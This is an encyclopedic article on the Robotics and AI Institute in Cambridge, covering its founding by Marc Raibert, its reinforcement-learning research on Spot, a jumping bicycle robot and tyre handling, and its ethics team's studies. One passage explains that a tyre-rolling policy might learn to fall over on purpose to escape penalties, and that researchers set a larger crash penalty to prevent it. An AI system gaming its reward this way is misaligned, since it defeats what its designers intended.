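# The Robotics and AI Institute (formerly the Boston Dynamics AI Institute)

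## What is the Institute, and what was it set up to do?

The Robotics and AI Institute, or RAI Institute, is a robotics research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a second office in Zurich. Its researchers study how robots move, handle objects and make sense of their surroundings. Marc Raibert, who founded the robot maker Boston Dynamics, launched the Institute in August 2022 with more than $400 million from Boston Dynamics and its owner, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank now owns the Institute. Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), a French summary of coverage by the trade publication The Robot Report, reported on 24 November 2026 that SoftBank had completed the purchase from Hyundai.

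### Raibert before the Institute

Raibert spent 18 years as an academic at Caltech, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, according to his Robotics Summit biography. His 1977 doctoral thesis was on motor control and learning. In 1980 he founded the Leg Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, where he built the first hopping robots that could balance themselves.

Most walking machines of the time kept enough feet on the ground to be stable at every instant. A machine with one leg cannot do that and stays up only by moving. Raibert, who described the work in his 1986 book *Legged Robots that Balance*, found that three fairly simple rules could keep such a machine going. The first set how hard the leg pushed, which determined the height of the hop. The second controlled forward speed by setting where the foot landed, since a foot that lands further ahead slows the body down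 and one that lands further back speeds it up. The third turned the hip while the foot was on the ground, to keep the body upright. Boston University's *CISE/Hariri Distinguished Speaker Marc Raibert* credits the laboratory with helping to establish the scientific basis for "highly dynamic robots".

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. According to an RAI Institute profile of him, he was not sure at the time that it would be a robotics company and thought it might end up selling modelling and simulation. It became famous for legged robots, including the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot, and it now sells Spot. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the Institute's launch that the company had worked mainly on research and development for most of its history. By the time Robert Playter took over as chief executive in late 2019, it was concentrating on robots it could sell. Raibert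 stayed on as chairman, but his interest had moved to what robots might do in the long run.

### The plan of August 2022

Hyundai announced the new laboratory on 12 August 2022, calling it a "research-first organization" that would work on the hardest problems in building advanced robots (RAI Institute, 2022). Raibert wanted machines "smarter, more agile, perceptive and safer than anything that exists today". He and Hyundai hoped such robots would raise industrial productivity, make work safer and help care for people with disabilities. Hyundai named four core areas: cognitive AI, athletic AI, organic hardware design, and ethics and policy. It did not define the three technical terms.

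Cognitive AI is the Institute's name for a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, understand them and plan a task. Raibert gave an example in an interview with Evan Ackerman of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published five days after the launch and quoted at length in Mind Matters' *New AI Institute Aims at “World’s Smartest” Intelligent Machines* (2022). He wanted a robot that could go into a factory, watch a person doing a job and figure out how to do it too. He said a visitor to his workshop could pick up almost any task within 15 minutes, while even a simple task for a robot took "a fleet of programmers". He described the goal as "currently science fiction" but thought that working on it for long enough with enough resources might bring progress.

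Suppose the job is to fit a hose to an engine. The robot has to pick out the worker's hands, the hose and the fitting from everything else in view, and divide continuous movement into steps. It then has to work out what each step is for, so that it copies pushing the hose until it clicks but ignores the worker's shifts in weight. It also has to reach the same result with a gripper instead of fingers, even when the hose is in a different place.

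Mind Matters asked whether new technology alone could achieve this, since a human observer brings motives, goals and a need to fit into a social setting. The worry seems partly misplaced, because a robot can copy a job without sharing the worker's reasons for wanting to do it well. But it does need some grasp of what the worker is trying to achieve, which programmers had been supplying by hand. Will Knight, who interviewed Raibert for WIRED, pointed out that people off camera provide most of the intelligence behind the robots' stunts in Boston Dynamics' popular videos. The Institute's researchers were to look for ways to let robots deal with complicated and unpredictable situations with little or no human help.

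Athletic AI is the control of a robot's body in fast, balanced or forceful movement, and it continues the work that began with the hopping machines. When Atlas lifts something heavy, the load pulls its body forward, so its legs have to respond to what its arms are doing. Boston Dynamics announced a joint project with the Institute on Atlas in *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning*. The aim is for the robot to learn this kind of coordination "without imposing strict requirements", rather than for engineers to try to prescribe every contact between the robot, the load and the floor.

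In 2022, the Institute called its research on robot bodies "organic hardware design." A patent that Raibert and Aaron Saunders received in 2012, before the Institute existed, addresses one problem in this area. A robot's leg carries little weight while it swings forward and a great deal when it lands. The patent describes a joint with at least two hydraulic pistons and a sensor that measures the load on them. Under a light load, a valve feeds fluid to one piston; above a set load, it feeds both. The joint can then be strong at landing without pumping fluid into both pistons for the rest of the stride. Asked in 2024 what makes a robot's movement look natural, Raibert started with good hardware and said that people who see no more need to innovate in it "are wrong" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Marc Raibert*).

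Ethics and policy had a less certain place in the plan. Hyundai listed it as one of four "core technical areas" in one paragraph of the announcement, but left it out of the paragraph on where the Institute would invest its resources. A typical question in this area is whether an army should be able to use a robot like Spot, and for what. Raibert himself brought up military use when Ackerman interviewed him.

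### How a robot learns a movement

An engineer can write the rules for a hop by hand, as Raibert did. In reinforcement learning, which the Institute uses in much of its work on movement, a program develops rules by trial and error. Roboticists call the trained program a policy. Many times a second, it converts sensor readings, such as the angles of the robot's joints and the tilt of its body, into motor commands. Each attempt produces a numerical reward, which might increase with distance covered and decrease if the robot falls over. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely, and the robot tries again.

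This can take millions of attempts, which would wear out a real robot, so most of the training happens in simulation. A computer calculates how the robot's body would move, and many copies of the robot can practise at once. In one of the Institute's demonstrations, simulated robots train in parallel to roll a tyre, and each skill takes a few hours on a single graphics processor, according to Le Fil Robotique.

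A simulator never matches the real world exactly. Its figures for the grip of the floor, the delay in a motor or the weight of the tyre may be slightly wrong, and a policy that has come to depend on them can work perfectly in simulation but make the robot fall over in the laboratory. Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. They can narrow it by measuring the real machine more carefully and correcting the simulator. They can also vary the simulated conditions at random during training, so that the policy has to cope with a range of values, such as slippery and rough floors, rather than rely on one.

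### Why a separate institute?

Hyundai wrote in the announcement that the Institute's culture would combine the best features of university research labs and corporate development labs. Raibert had worked for many years in both, and the way he set up the Institute suggests what he thought each lacked.

A product company has to choose problems it can solve in time for a customer, but nobody could predict when a robot that learns a job by watching would be ready. This kind of research also costs money for years before it earns any. The Investor's *Automaker may swap US AI research arm for SoftBank's remaining stake*, a Korean press report from before the sale, said the Institute's spending on long-term research could hurt Boston Dynamics' financial results and worry potential shareholders.

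The case against doing this work in a university is less explicit. In the launch announcement Raibert stressed "sustained funding and excellent technical support", and in the RAI Institute's *Shaping the future of robotics* he promises recruits equipment, facilities, computing and staff. Academic laboratories often find these hard to provide. They tend to run on grants that last a few years and to rely heavily on doctoral students, who have theses to write and leave when they finish. This makes it hard to maintain a collection of complicated robots, or to work on one problem, for a decade.

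Raibert planned to hire permanent researchers and engineers, give them a company's technical resources and free them from having to make a product. The weakness of this plan is that a laboratory with nothing to sell depends on an owner willing to wait for returns, and Hyundai described its $400 million only as an initial investment.

### Three names

The Institute began as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute. Hyundai said in a footnote to the launch announcement that the name might change when the organisation registered as a company, but didn't give a reason. A shorter name was in use a year later, when MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines introduced Raibert as being "of the AI Institute" in a video of 28 August 2023 (CBMM, 2023). The podcaster Lex Fridman was still using the original name in February 2024.

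The Institute had its present name, the Robotics and AI Institute, by 2025, the year in the copyright line on its leadership page. The name seems to have changed around the time Raibert gave a distinguished-speaker lecture at Boston University. The university's advertisement for the lecture called him executive director of the "AI Institute", while *Making the Future Happen with Marc Raibert*, Grzybowski's write-up for the university of what looks like the same lecture, calls him executive director of the RAI Institute.

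### People and places

The Institute's leadership page, which has a 2025 copyright line, lists Raibert as founder and executive director. Al Rizzi, the chief technology officer, has been at the Institute since its launch. By then he had spent more than 25 years building robots that move dynamically. Like Raibert, he came from Boston Dynamics, where he had spent nearly 17 of those years as chief scientist and directed research on BigDog, Spot and several other machines.

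The RAI Institute's *The Team* also lists leaders with closer ties to universities. Jessica Hodgins, the vice president for research, comes from Carnegie Mellon, and Marco Hutter, who runs the Zurich office, became known for his work on four-legged robots at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Mark Keck heads engineering and Ben Lubetsky is chief operating officer.

The main campus is at 145 Broadway in Kendall Square, a Cambridge district next to MIT with many research laboratories. Hyundai mentioned only this site in its announcement. The Zurich office, which came later, is beside Oerlikon station in the north of the city. In 2022 Hyundai said that the Institute would hire researchers, engineers and technicians at all levels. The Institute was still recruiting when SoftBank took over, and Le Fil Robotique counted 24 open positions at the time, including internships, in fields from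 robot learning and simulation to navigation and hardware engineering.

Hyundai also said at the launch that the Institute would work with universities and corporate research labs. One result is a visiting fellows programme for academic researchers.

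## What has its research on movement and intelligence produced?

The Institute's best-measured results are in movement. Its researchers have made Spot run at more than three times its standard top speed, built a bicycle robot that can jump onto a table a metre high, and trained Spot to roll and stack car tyres. In all this work, people still define the robot's task, usually as a numerical score. In 2022 Raibert described a robot that would learn a factory job by watching someone do it, but that remains a distant goal.

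### A faster Spot

Spot's standard controller has a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) got the robot to run at 5.2 metres per second, or about 19 kilometres per hour. They replaced the standard controller with a policy that directs all 12 leg motors, using a Boston Dynamics research kit that lets outside programs control the motors.

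The main obstacle for Miller and colleagues was the gap between simulation and reality. A first policy, trained without a good model of Spot's motors, reached only 3.7 or 3.8 metres per second on the real robot (the paper gives both figures). The motors produced less torque, or turning force, than the simulator predicted, and the legs swung forward too slowly. The team used recordings of the robot in motion to work out which of the simulator's figures were wrong, rather than taking the robot apart to measure its motors.

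The researchers made the recordings by running an early policy on Spot and logging the position and speed of each joint, along with the policy's commands. The robot performed four sequences five times each: running forward at 4 metres per second, moving in each of six directions, following random commands and following a human operator. They then gave simulated robots the same commands.

Miller and colleagues next measured how far the simulated data differed from the recordings. They compared the overall spread of values and ignored the order of events. In a moment-by-moment comparison, a small error at the start soon puts the simulated robot in a different position from the real one, which distorts every later comparison. Resetting the simulator to match the real robot at each instant would avoid this, but Spot's own sensors can't supply everything a reset needs, such as the height of the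 body. One of the team's two measures was the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set have to move to match those in the other.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a real joint moves at speeds of 1, 2 and 4, and the simulated joint at 1, 3 and 5. With both lists sorted, the differences between the pairs are 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If adding friction to the simulated joint changes its speeds to 1, 2 and 5, the distance falls to (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, which suggests that the simulator had too little friction. The method ignores the order in which the speeds occur, so a simulated joint that went through the right speeds in the wrong order would still have a distance of zero. The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, converts each value into a longer list of features and compares the averages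 of those lists.

The researchers tuned the simulator by scoring it with different values for eight unknowns: two for friction in the joints and six for how much torque a motor can deliver at different speeds. A search program tried ten combinations at a time, shifted towards those with the best scores and repeated this 100 times. The friction values started at zero and ended at 0.180 newton metres for the knees and 0.008 for the hips. The higher value for the knees is physically plausible because Spot's knees work through a screw mechanism that creates extra friction.

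Miller and colleagues then trained a new policy in the corrected simulator, which needed only one round of tuning, and put it on the robot. Spot kept up 5.2 metres per second on a rubberised outdoor running track, using a gait in which all four feet leave the ground for part of each stride. That gait had failed on the robot before the tuning. The policy could also recover from slips on plexiglass covered in soapy water, even after a knee hit the ground.

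The striking gain in speed over the standard controller reflects several changes at once, and Boston Dynamics presumably designed that controller more for reliability on customers' sites than for speed. The first learned policy is a better baseline. The better motor model added about 1.5 metres per second to that policy's top speed, although the team also made small changes to the reward. Miller and colleagues don't report how many runs each top speed is based on. The real legs also still swing more slowly than the simulated ones, which they attribute to limits on Spot's power supply that their simulator leaves out.

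### The jumping bicycle

Boston Dynamics presented the faster Spot together with the Ultra Mobility Vehicle (UMV), "an autonomous bicycle that can jump". The Institute designed the UMV, which uses similar training techniques. Wheels are fast and efficient on flat ground but can't get over a high kerb. Legs can get over obstacles, but a four-legged robot typically needs 12 motors to move them, which add weight and can break. The UMV is an attempt to combine the advantages of both in a machine with very few moving parts.

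*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that weighs 23.5 kilograms and is 0.8 metres tall when it crouches. The lower part is a children's push bike with motors for the steering and the rear wheel. In place of a rider it has a heavy "head", which contains the battery, the computer and the most powerful motors. These motors move the head through a linkage. To jump, the robot throws its head upwards and the bicycle follows. Swinging the head to the side helps it balance on the rear wheel alone. The version in *LineRides* (2026) weighs 26 kilograms, about 18 of which are in the upper part.

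This top-heavy shape came from simulations. Bokser and colleagues compared a range of possible bodies, mainly by how high they could jump. Extra weight in the head reduced jump height much less than extra weight lower down, so they moved as many parts as they could upwards. This is probably the clearest example in the Institute's work of what it called organic hardware design in 2022, since the researchers chose the body to suit the movements they wanted. One drawback is that a jump onto a one-metre table draws up to 4.5 kilowatts, and the team had to loosen the limits that protect the battery, which shortens its life.

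All the robot's controllers are learned policies. To learn the jumping policy, the simulated robot starts in a pit and earns rewards for moving towards and reaching a goal outside it, with no instruction to jump. The pit is shallow or absent at first and gets deeper as the robot succeeds, until jumping is the only way out. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training at a single fixed depth did not work.

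An attempt ends at once if the robot lands too hard, uses too much power or pushes a joint to its limit. The robot then misses the rewards it could still have earned, so the policy learns to stay within what the hardware can take. The robot rides up close to the table, tips its front upwards and climbs on with what Fahmi and colleagues call a "snake-like" motion, which seems to need less thrust than a flying leap.

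Flips and other tricks are harder to describe with a simple reward. Humanoid researchers can use recordings of people as examples, but nobody has a library of movements for a bicycle with a motorised head. For the flip, the Institute's team gave the policy a rough reference movement that the real robot could not perform, and rewarded it for getting as close as it could. For bunny hops and three-point turns, the reference was little more than a path through space.

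On the real robot, Bokser and colleagues report a top speed of 8 metres per second and 15 consecutive jumps onto and off a one-metre table. For comparison, they list two four-legged robots with wheels for feet at 6 and 10 metres per second. In Fahmi and colleagues' tests of individual stunts, the robot succeeded in 94% of attempts with one table, 67% with two in a row and 50% with three. The tests with two and three tables were harder partly because each policy faced one more table than it had in training. In a longer routine, the robot got up from lying upside down, jumped on and off a table, did a front flip and lay down again, succeeding 97% of the time.

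These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the team ran its stunts "several times on several robots without failures". Fahmi and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are low when there is more than one table, and say the robot struggles when it has to place its wheels accurately. Their software also relies on hand-written rules to switch between policies.

Perception is the larger gap. In the laboratory, the robot works out where it is with help from a motion-capture system, which tracks markers with cameras around the room. The system also locates the table, and the robot gets the table's height from a map made in advance. A navigation feature that plans a route around obstacles and parks the robot in a pile of foam worked 15 times in a row, but it relied on the same kind of help. Bokser and colleagues say the UMV has also run outdoors using only its own sensors,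 but their measurements come from the laboratory.

The Institute's videos show a wider range of machines than these experiments. They include Roadrunner, a two-legged robot on wheels, and a robot that throws, catches and hits a baseball. A video is good evidence that a robot did something at least once, but little evidence of how often it fails. The captions can be informative, though. RAI Institute's *Stunting with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits learning with the UMV's "driving, landings, balance, and track-stands" (a track-stand is balancing on the spot), but doesn't mention the take-offs, which a learned policy controlled in the 2026 experiments.

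### Moving heavy objects

Many robots handle objects by gripping them and moving slowly enough that momentum hardly matters. The RAI Institute wants its robots to also push, roll and tap objects, and to use their momentum. A car tyre is a good test because the one in its experiments weighs 15 kilograms, while Spot's arm can lift at most 11 kilograms, and only 5 for any length of time. To stand the tyre up, Spot has to use its legs and body as well as its arm while keeping its balance.

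*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLIC, a system that lets Spot use a leg as a second arm. ReLIC assigns each limb either to handling the object or to walking. A conventional controller moves the limbs that handle the object, and a learned policy keeps the robot steady on the others, using a bouncing gait if only three legs are free. As with the running Spot, the first policy did not transfer well from simulation to the real robot, so the researchers used data from the robot to correct the simulated motors and then trained the policy further.

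The researchers tested the system on 12 real tasks, including carrying a yoga ball, using a tyre pump and moving a chair, with ten attempts at each task for every version of the system. The average success rate was 78.9%. A single policy that learned to control the whole body failed on most of the tasks, as did a planner that worked out the movements as it went. The comparison is strong evidence for dividing up the problem, because the researchers tried these alternatives on the real robot too.

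Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Sumo*, kept the ReLIC policy for balance and movement and added a planner on top. Twenty times a second, the planner simulates 32 slightly different courses of action over the next second and a half. It scores each one with a formula that might penalise the tyre's distance from an upright position, then uses the three best to guide its next set of guesses. Nobody tells the robot which limb to use. It may end up levering the tyre with its arm, a front leg or its body, depending on how the tyre is lying. Zhang and colleagues tried eight tasks on a real Spot, ten times each:

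| Task | Weight of object | Successes out of 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a tyre up | 15 kg | 10 | 9.2 s |
| Stand a crowd barrier up | 16 kg | 9 | 10.5 s |
| Stand a traffic cone up | 3.5 kg | 9 | 10.2 s |
| Stand a chair up | 16.5 kg | 8 | 27.3 s |
| Stack one tyre on another | 15 kg | 8 | 16.5 s |
| Drag a crowd barrier | 15 kg | 9 | 20.2 s |
| Drag a tyre rack | 10 kg | 9 | 19.1 s |
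| Push a large box | 20 kg | 10 | 38.3 s |

Sumo was compared with other methods only in simulation, where it moved each of five objects to a goal in at least 80% of 20 attempts. A planner without the learned policy underneath succeeded in no more than 50% of attempts with any object. A policy trained from scratch did about as well as Sumo with a box, a chair and a cone, but much worse with a tyre and a tyre rack.

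Zhang and colleagues also argue that planning makes new objects easier to deal with. A policy trained to push a box did poorly with a tyre, while Sumo could switch between them without more training. The test favours Sumo to some extent, because its planner received an accurate model of each new object, while the policy received no description of the object's shape or weight. In a warehouse full of unfamiliar objects, someone or something would have to produce those models. For the real robot, the researchers also wrote a separate scoring formula for each task, with extra terms to prevent falls and check the robot's grip.

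Rolling a tyre is harder to plan, because the tyre can topple at any moment and its friction with the floor is difficult to simulate. The Institute first trained a policy for this with a detailed reward, which guided the robot's body and arm into useful positions. Each training run took about 24 hours, so it was slow to test changes to the reward.

*Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use a much simpler reward. The robot gets 0 when the tyre is at the goal, −1 for every other step and a single large penalty for crashing. Each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so a robot that never reaches the goal gets a total of −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. The researchers set the crash penalty at −200 because a policy that kept failing might otherwise learn to fall over on purpose to stop losing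 points.

A robot making random movements almost never gets a tyre to the goal, so such a simple reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Schuck and colleagues solved this by running a planner similar to Sumo's in simulation to produce examples of the task. They could adjust the planner in minutes because it needed no training. At first, these examples made up half the data the policy learned from, and the researchers phased them out once it began to succeed by itself. Without the examples, the policy learned none of the harder tasks.

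On the real Spot, the trained policies rolled the tyre in 8 of 10 attempts, stood it up in 10 of 10 and pushed a box in 9 of 10. In simulation, they finished every task faster than the planner that had supplied their examples, in some cases by more than 50%. Schuck and colleagues note, however, that the policies refined the planner's approach and did not discover a completely different one.

The Institute had already shown Spot stacking tyres in a video, *From Walking to Working* (2025). The Institute's caption describes the behaviour as "fully autonomous", which is fair for the choice of movements. According to the caption, however, motion capture supplied the position data and an external computer did the heavy calculation. Sumo's experiments used the same setup.

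### Watch, understand, do

The Institute calls its plan for robots that learn jobs from people "watch, understand, do". One of its goals is bicycle repair. Many of the parts are small and greasy, and some are hidden behind others. The mechanic also has to diagnose the fault. A chain may slip because it is worn or because the gears are out of line, and the two faults need different repairs, so a robot that copied the mechanic's hand movements on the next bicycle would probably fix the wrong thing.

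The tyre experiments mostly deal with the "do" part of "watch, understand, do". Motion capture replaces watching, and the researchers supply the understanding when they write a reward or a scoring formula. This has let them make progress on forceful movement without waiting for better perception, but the high success rates are weak evidence of how Spot would perform in an ordinary garage.

In one version of ReLIC, a person describes the task in ordinary language, and a vision-language model, a program trained on both images and text, uses pictures from Spot's cameras to determine where the robot should touch the object. Zhu and colleagues tested this version on only some of their 12 tasks, and most of their best results came from the version in which a person specified the movements directly. Even so, the robot used its cameras and a general knowledge of objects to turn a request into an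 action, which is part of what the Institute means by cognitive AI.

Other work tries to reduce how much human help robots need while learning. Lindahl (2024), writing for Carnegie Mellon, describes how Institute researchers worked with the university's Russell Mendonca and Deepak Pathak to develop mobile robots that learn by trial and error. The system steers the robot towards useful contact with objects and gives it some basic knowledge of the task, so it spends less time moving aimlessly.

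Robots that learn from people may also face a problem that Schuck and colleagues had with their planner, which could move a tyre by kicking it, pushing it with a shoulder or stepping inside it. A policy trained on a mixture of these methods failed, even though most of the examples were successful, so they had to restrict the planner to one method. The problem need not be permanent, because other kinds of policy can represent several methods at once. But two mechanics will often fix the same bicycle in different ways, and a robot that watches both will have to recognise that they are doing the same job.

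## What does the Institute do about ethics and safety?

In a 2022 statement quoted by The Robot Report, Raibert promised robots that would be "safer working with people", and Hyundai listed ethics and policy among the new laboratory's research areas. The Institute has since set up an ethics team under Kate Darling, an expert on how people respond to robots. Its researchers have published studies of which jobs robots should do and how the public feels about robots. Most people would probably take "safer" to mean less likely to injure someone, and neither subject has much to do with that.

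### What "safe" can mean

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a robot hands coffee to a frail resident. To avoid hurting anyone, the robot has to notice hazards, predict the results of different actions and choose the safest. The Institute's experiments on movement give little evidence about this kind of safety, because they mainly measured speed and success rates. The bicycle robot's training did discourage hard landings, but that was to protect the robot.

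Most of the Institute's published ethics research is about which uses of robots are acceptable. This matters for safety because a robot that never bumps into anyone can still do harm if its owner uses it to spy on people or to carry a gun.

Another common concern in AI safety is that a system will pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The Institute's engineers met a small version of this problem in the tyre experiments, where Spot might have learned to fall over on purpose, but they treated it as a training detail. The two ethics studies described below don't deal with unintended goals.

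### Darling's team

Raibert was still putting together an ethics team when he spoke to TIME in 2023. The Institute announced Darling's appointment in *AI Institute Launches Ethics Research* (2023) on 26 September that year. She came from the MIT Media Lab, where she had studied how people interact with robots for about 15 years, and has a background in law and economics. Her team was to run experiments on questions such as how robots affect the workplace, produce data that others could use in decisions about ethics and policy, and organise talks and workshops.

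Darling's title in 2023 was "Lead, Ethics & Policy", according to *Kate Darling*, a conference biography from MIT Technology Review. She now leads a team called Robotics, Ethics & Society, though she still describes her work as an attempt to influence policy as well as design. Boston Dynamics listed "ethics related to robotics" as one of the Institute's four core research areas when it announced the joint project on Atlas. However, the Institute's leadership page lists the heads of finance and personnel but not Darling. This may mean that ethics has a lower standing than the technical work, though a web page is weak evidence of whose advice the directors take.

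In a lecture at Duke University, described in Duke Sanford's *Wilson Lecture Kate Darling Brings Joy Humor and Urgency*, Darling said that people tend to treat anything that moves by itself as if it had intentions. Engineers designed Spot to be stable and mobile, not lovable, yet people respond to it with fear or affection. Giving a robot eyes, a name or a voice can backfire if it then behaves in ways people don't expect. Darling prefers to compare robots with animals, which people have long worked with because their abilities differ from ours. She would like more investment in machines that help people do their jobs better instead of replacing them.

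### Which jobs should robots do?

Roboticists often justify their research by saying that robots will take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. To find out what they mean, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, including Darling, collected 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase (*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, 2026). Only 25 of the papers (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer.

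Some of this vagueness is harmless, since an engineer writing about motor control has little reason to define a phrase from the opening paragraph. But the vagueness supports Nakajima and colleagues' concern that roboticists may seem to agree about which jobs are undesirable without having checked whether they do.

The researchers took their definitions of dangerous, dirty and dull work from social science. Dangerous work causes injuries or a risk of harm. Dirty work carries a stigma, which can come from handling rubbish or dead bodies, serving people whom society looks down on, or doing something others consider immoral. Dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little control. Outsiders can easily misjudge all three kinds of work. By some estimates, official records miss up to 70% of workplace injuries. Some women in India value the long walk to collect firewood, which looks like drudgery,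 as a time to talk and support each other.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore want roboticists to look at injury statistics, surveys and workers' own accounts before deciding what to automate. They apply this approach to refuse collection. In the United States, refuse and recycling collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average. About 57% say they make repetitive motions continually, and only 39% say they are free to decide their tasks, priorities or goals. But studies also show that they enjoy the variety of the job and the company of their crew and the people on their routes.

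A truck with a mechanical arm can save workers from lifting heavy bins, but it leaves a single driver in the cab with a joystick, possibly watched by a camera. Nakajima and colleagues ask whether designers could prevent the injuries while keeping some of the company and freedom of working in a crew, without rejecting such trucks. Their method identifies this conflict but doesn't show how to settle it. The example also omits the lost wages of crew members who are no longer needed, which may matter more than the driver's loss of variety.

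It is too early to tell whether the method will affect what engineers build. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't use such frameworks because adapting them takes too much effort. They are building a database to make the information easier to find, and they plan to study how roboticists use the method.

### Spot in a shopping mall

Other researchers at the Institute have studied how a short encounter with a robot changes people's opinions. In the summer of 2025, the Institute opened a free "Robot Lab" in the CambridgeSide shopping mall. Almost 11,000 people visited in ten weeks, and they could drive Spot around an obstacle course with a simplified game controller. *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 753 drivers aged eight and over, taken just before and after their turn. Park works at the MIT Media Lab, and her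 co-authors include Jessica Hodgins, the Institute's vice president for research.

The organisers decorated the course as a factory, home, hospital or disaster site, and changed the theme every few weeks. Half the drives lasted three and a half minutes or less. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel meeting a robot in each of five places and how well a robot would work there.

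| Place | Comfort before | Change | Suitability before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
| Outdoors or disaster site | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |

All the increases were statistically significant, but most were small. The theme of the course made little difference to how suitable people thought robots were. Those who drove Spot through a mock home also rated robots as more suitable for offices and hospitals afterward. Before driving, people thought robots would work very well at disaster sites but were much less comfortable about meeting one there. Park and colleagues suggest that images of four-legged robots in military and police roles may contribute to this unease.

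Driving Spot also seems to have changed what people wanted a robot for. The share who mentioned entertainment or play rose from 7.5% to 19.4%, while the share who mentioned heavy labour fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. Afterwards, 74% said they felt excited and 12% nervous.

These results may not last. People answered the second survey within minutes of an enjoyable experience, and there was no comparison group, such as people who watched a video of Spot instead. The RAI Institute calls the long-term effect an open question. The drivers also sat at a desk outside the course, while staff stood ready with an emergency stop. Meeting a robot in a hospital corridor, with nobody nearby controlling it, would be very different.

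The RAI Institute complains that people get their opinions of robots from pop culture and social media rather than from accurate information about what robots can and can't do. But the survey measured how people felt about robots, not how much they knew, so a visitor who left trusting robots too much would have counted as an improvement. In her Duke lecture, Darling described a study in which explaining how a robot worked didn't change children's trust in it, and only lessons on ethics and society had even a slight effect.

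### Raibert on fear, regulation and military use

Raibert also thinks that some public fears are misplaced. In the 2022 IEEE Spectrum interview that Mind Matters quoted, he said that thinking about ethics always brought four subjects to mind: military use, jobs, killer robots and a robot takeover. He expected robots to do some people's jobs, create new ones and make existing ones safer and easier. He said the fears about killer robots and a takeover had "the least grounding in what's really happening". He again dismissed fears of a takeover at a conference in Riyadh in February 2025, according to Arab News' *Boston Dynamics founder not concerned about robot takeover, warns against overregulation* (2025).

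Part of his reasoning is that robots are still very limited. He told TIME that they are "as dumb as toasters". He also compared AI to a one-year-old child, saying nobody would refuse to teach the child for fear of the horrible things it might do one day. Playter made a related point as head of Boston Dynamics. In *Robert Playter Statement*, he said that people see a robot move like an animal or a person and wrongly assume it has general intelligence.

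This is a reasonable answer to someone who is afraid of today's Spot. It is less convincing about the robots Raibert hopes to build, since the Institute aims to make them much smarter. Those robots would also need safeguards against causing harm while they learn.

In Riyadh, Raibert accepted that some regulation was necessary and said it made sense for mature uses of the technology. He worried that "overregulation" at an early stage would deprive people of benefits such as help for the elderly and disabled. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer put more weight on early protection in an article for The Atlantic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), they want regulation to make robots safer as they become more advanced, and comprehensive safety standards even for the most futuristic machines. The disagreement is partly about timing. If regulators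 wait, they can see how people use a robot, but it may hurt someone before they act.

Raibert has been less clear about military use. In 2022 he called it "a very complex thing" and said he was not embarrassed about his opinions, but he did not explain them. Boston Dynamics' robots already guard military bases, according to TIME. Arab News published a photograph of one of the robots patrolling Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort for the US Secret Service.

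In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Fortune's *Is it too early to worry about killer weaponized robots* (2022) linked the letter to sightings of makeshift armed robots, including a four-legged machine, apparently from Russia, with an automatic rifle on its back. It is unclear whether the Institute signed the letter or has its own weapons policy, and the 2023 announcement of Darling's appointment mentions neither. A promise not to arm robots would still allow unarmed surveillance and policing, which Mind Matters saw as a likely ethical problem, especially in "unfree nations".

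### Ethics research inside a robotics laboratory

When the mall study took place, Hyundai owned the Institute and controlled Boston Dynamics, which sells Spot. Hyundai was paying for the research and stood to benefit from a finding that people warm to robots after driving one. Visitors may not have known this. In an article for MassLive that Stirm Group reposted, Scott Kirsner noted that the Robot Lab carried the Institute's branding, with no sign of Hyundai or Boston Dynamics. Hyundai's interest is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but a company's interests can influence which questions researchers ask. Park and colleagues treated greater acceptance of robots as a good result and did not investigate when people might be right to feel uneasy.

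Darling has made a similar argument about companion apps. At Duke she described apps that use emotional cues to sell paid upgrades, and said that only regulation could deal with the problem because "No one else has an incentive to do anything." Robot makers also have products to sell, so their own ethics teams probably wouldn't be enough to restrain them. The AI Institute asked Darling's team to produce data and encourage discussion, but did not mention any power to block a project.

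The case for doing this research inside the laboratory is that it can affect a robot before anyone sells it. Raibert said he had set up the team to make the most of the opportunities in robotics and AI "while minimizing the risks", and the announcement of Darling's appointment described the research data as a guide for engineers as well as for public debate. A social scientist who works alongside the engineers can at least raise the question of how their choices affect people. Darling told her Duke audience that no standards force designers to think about this.

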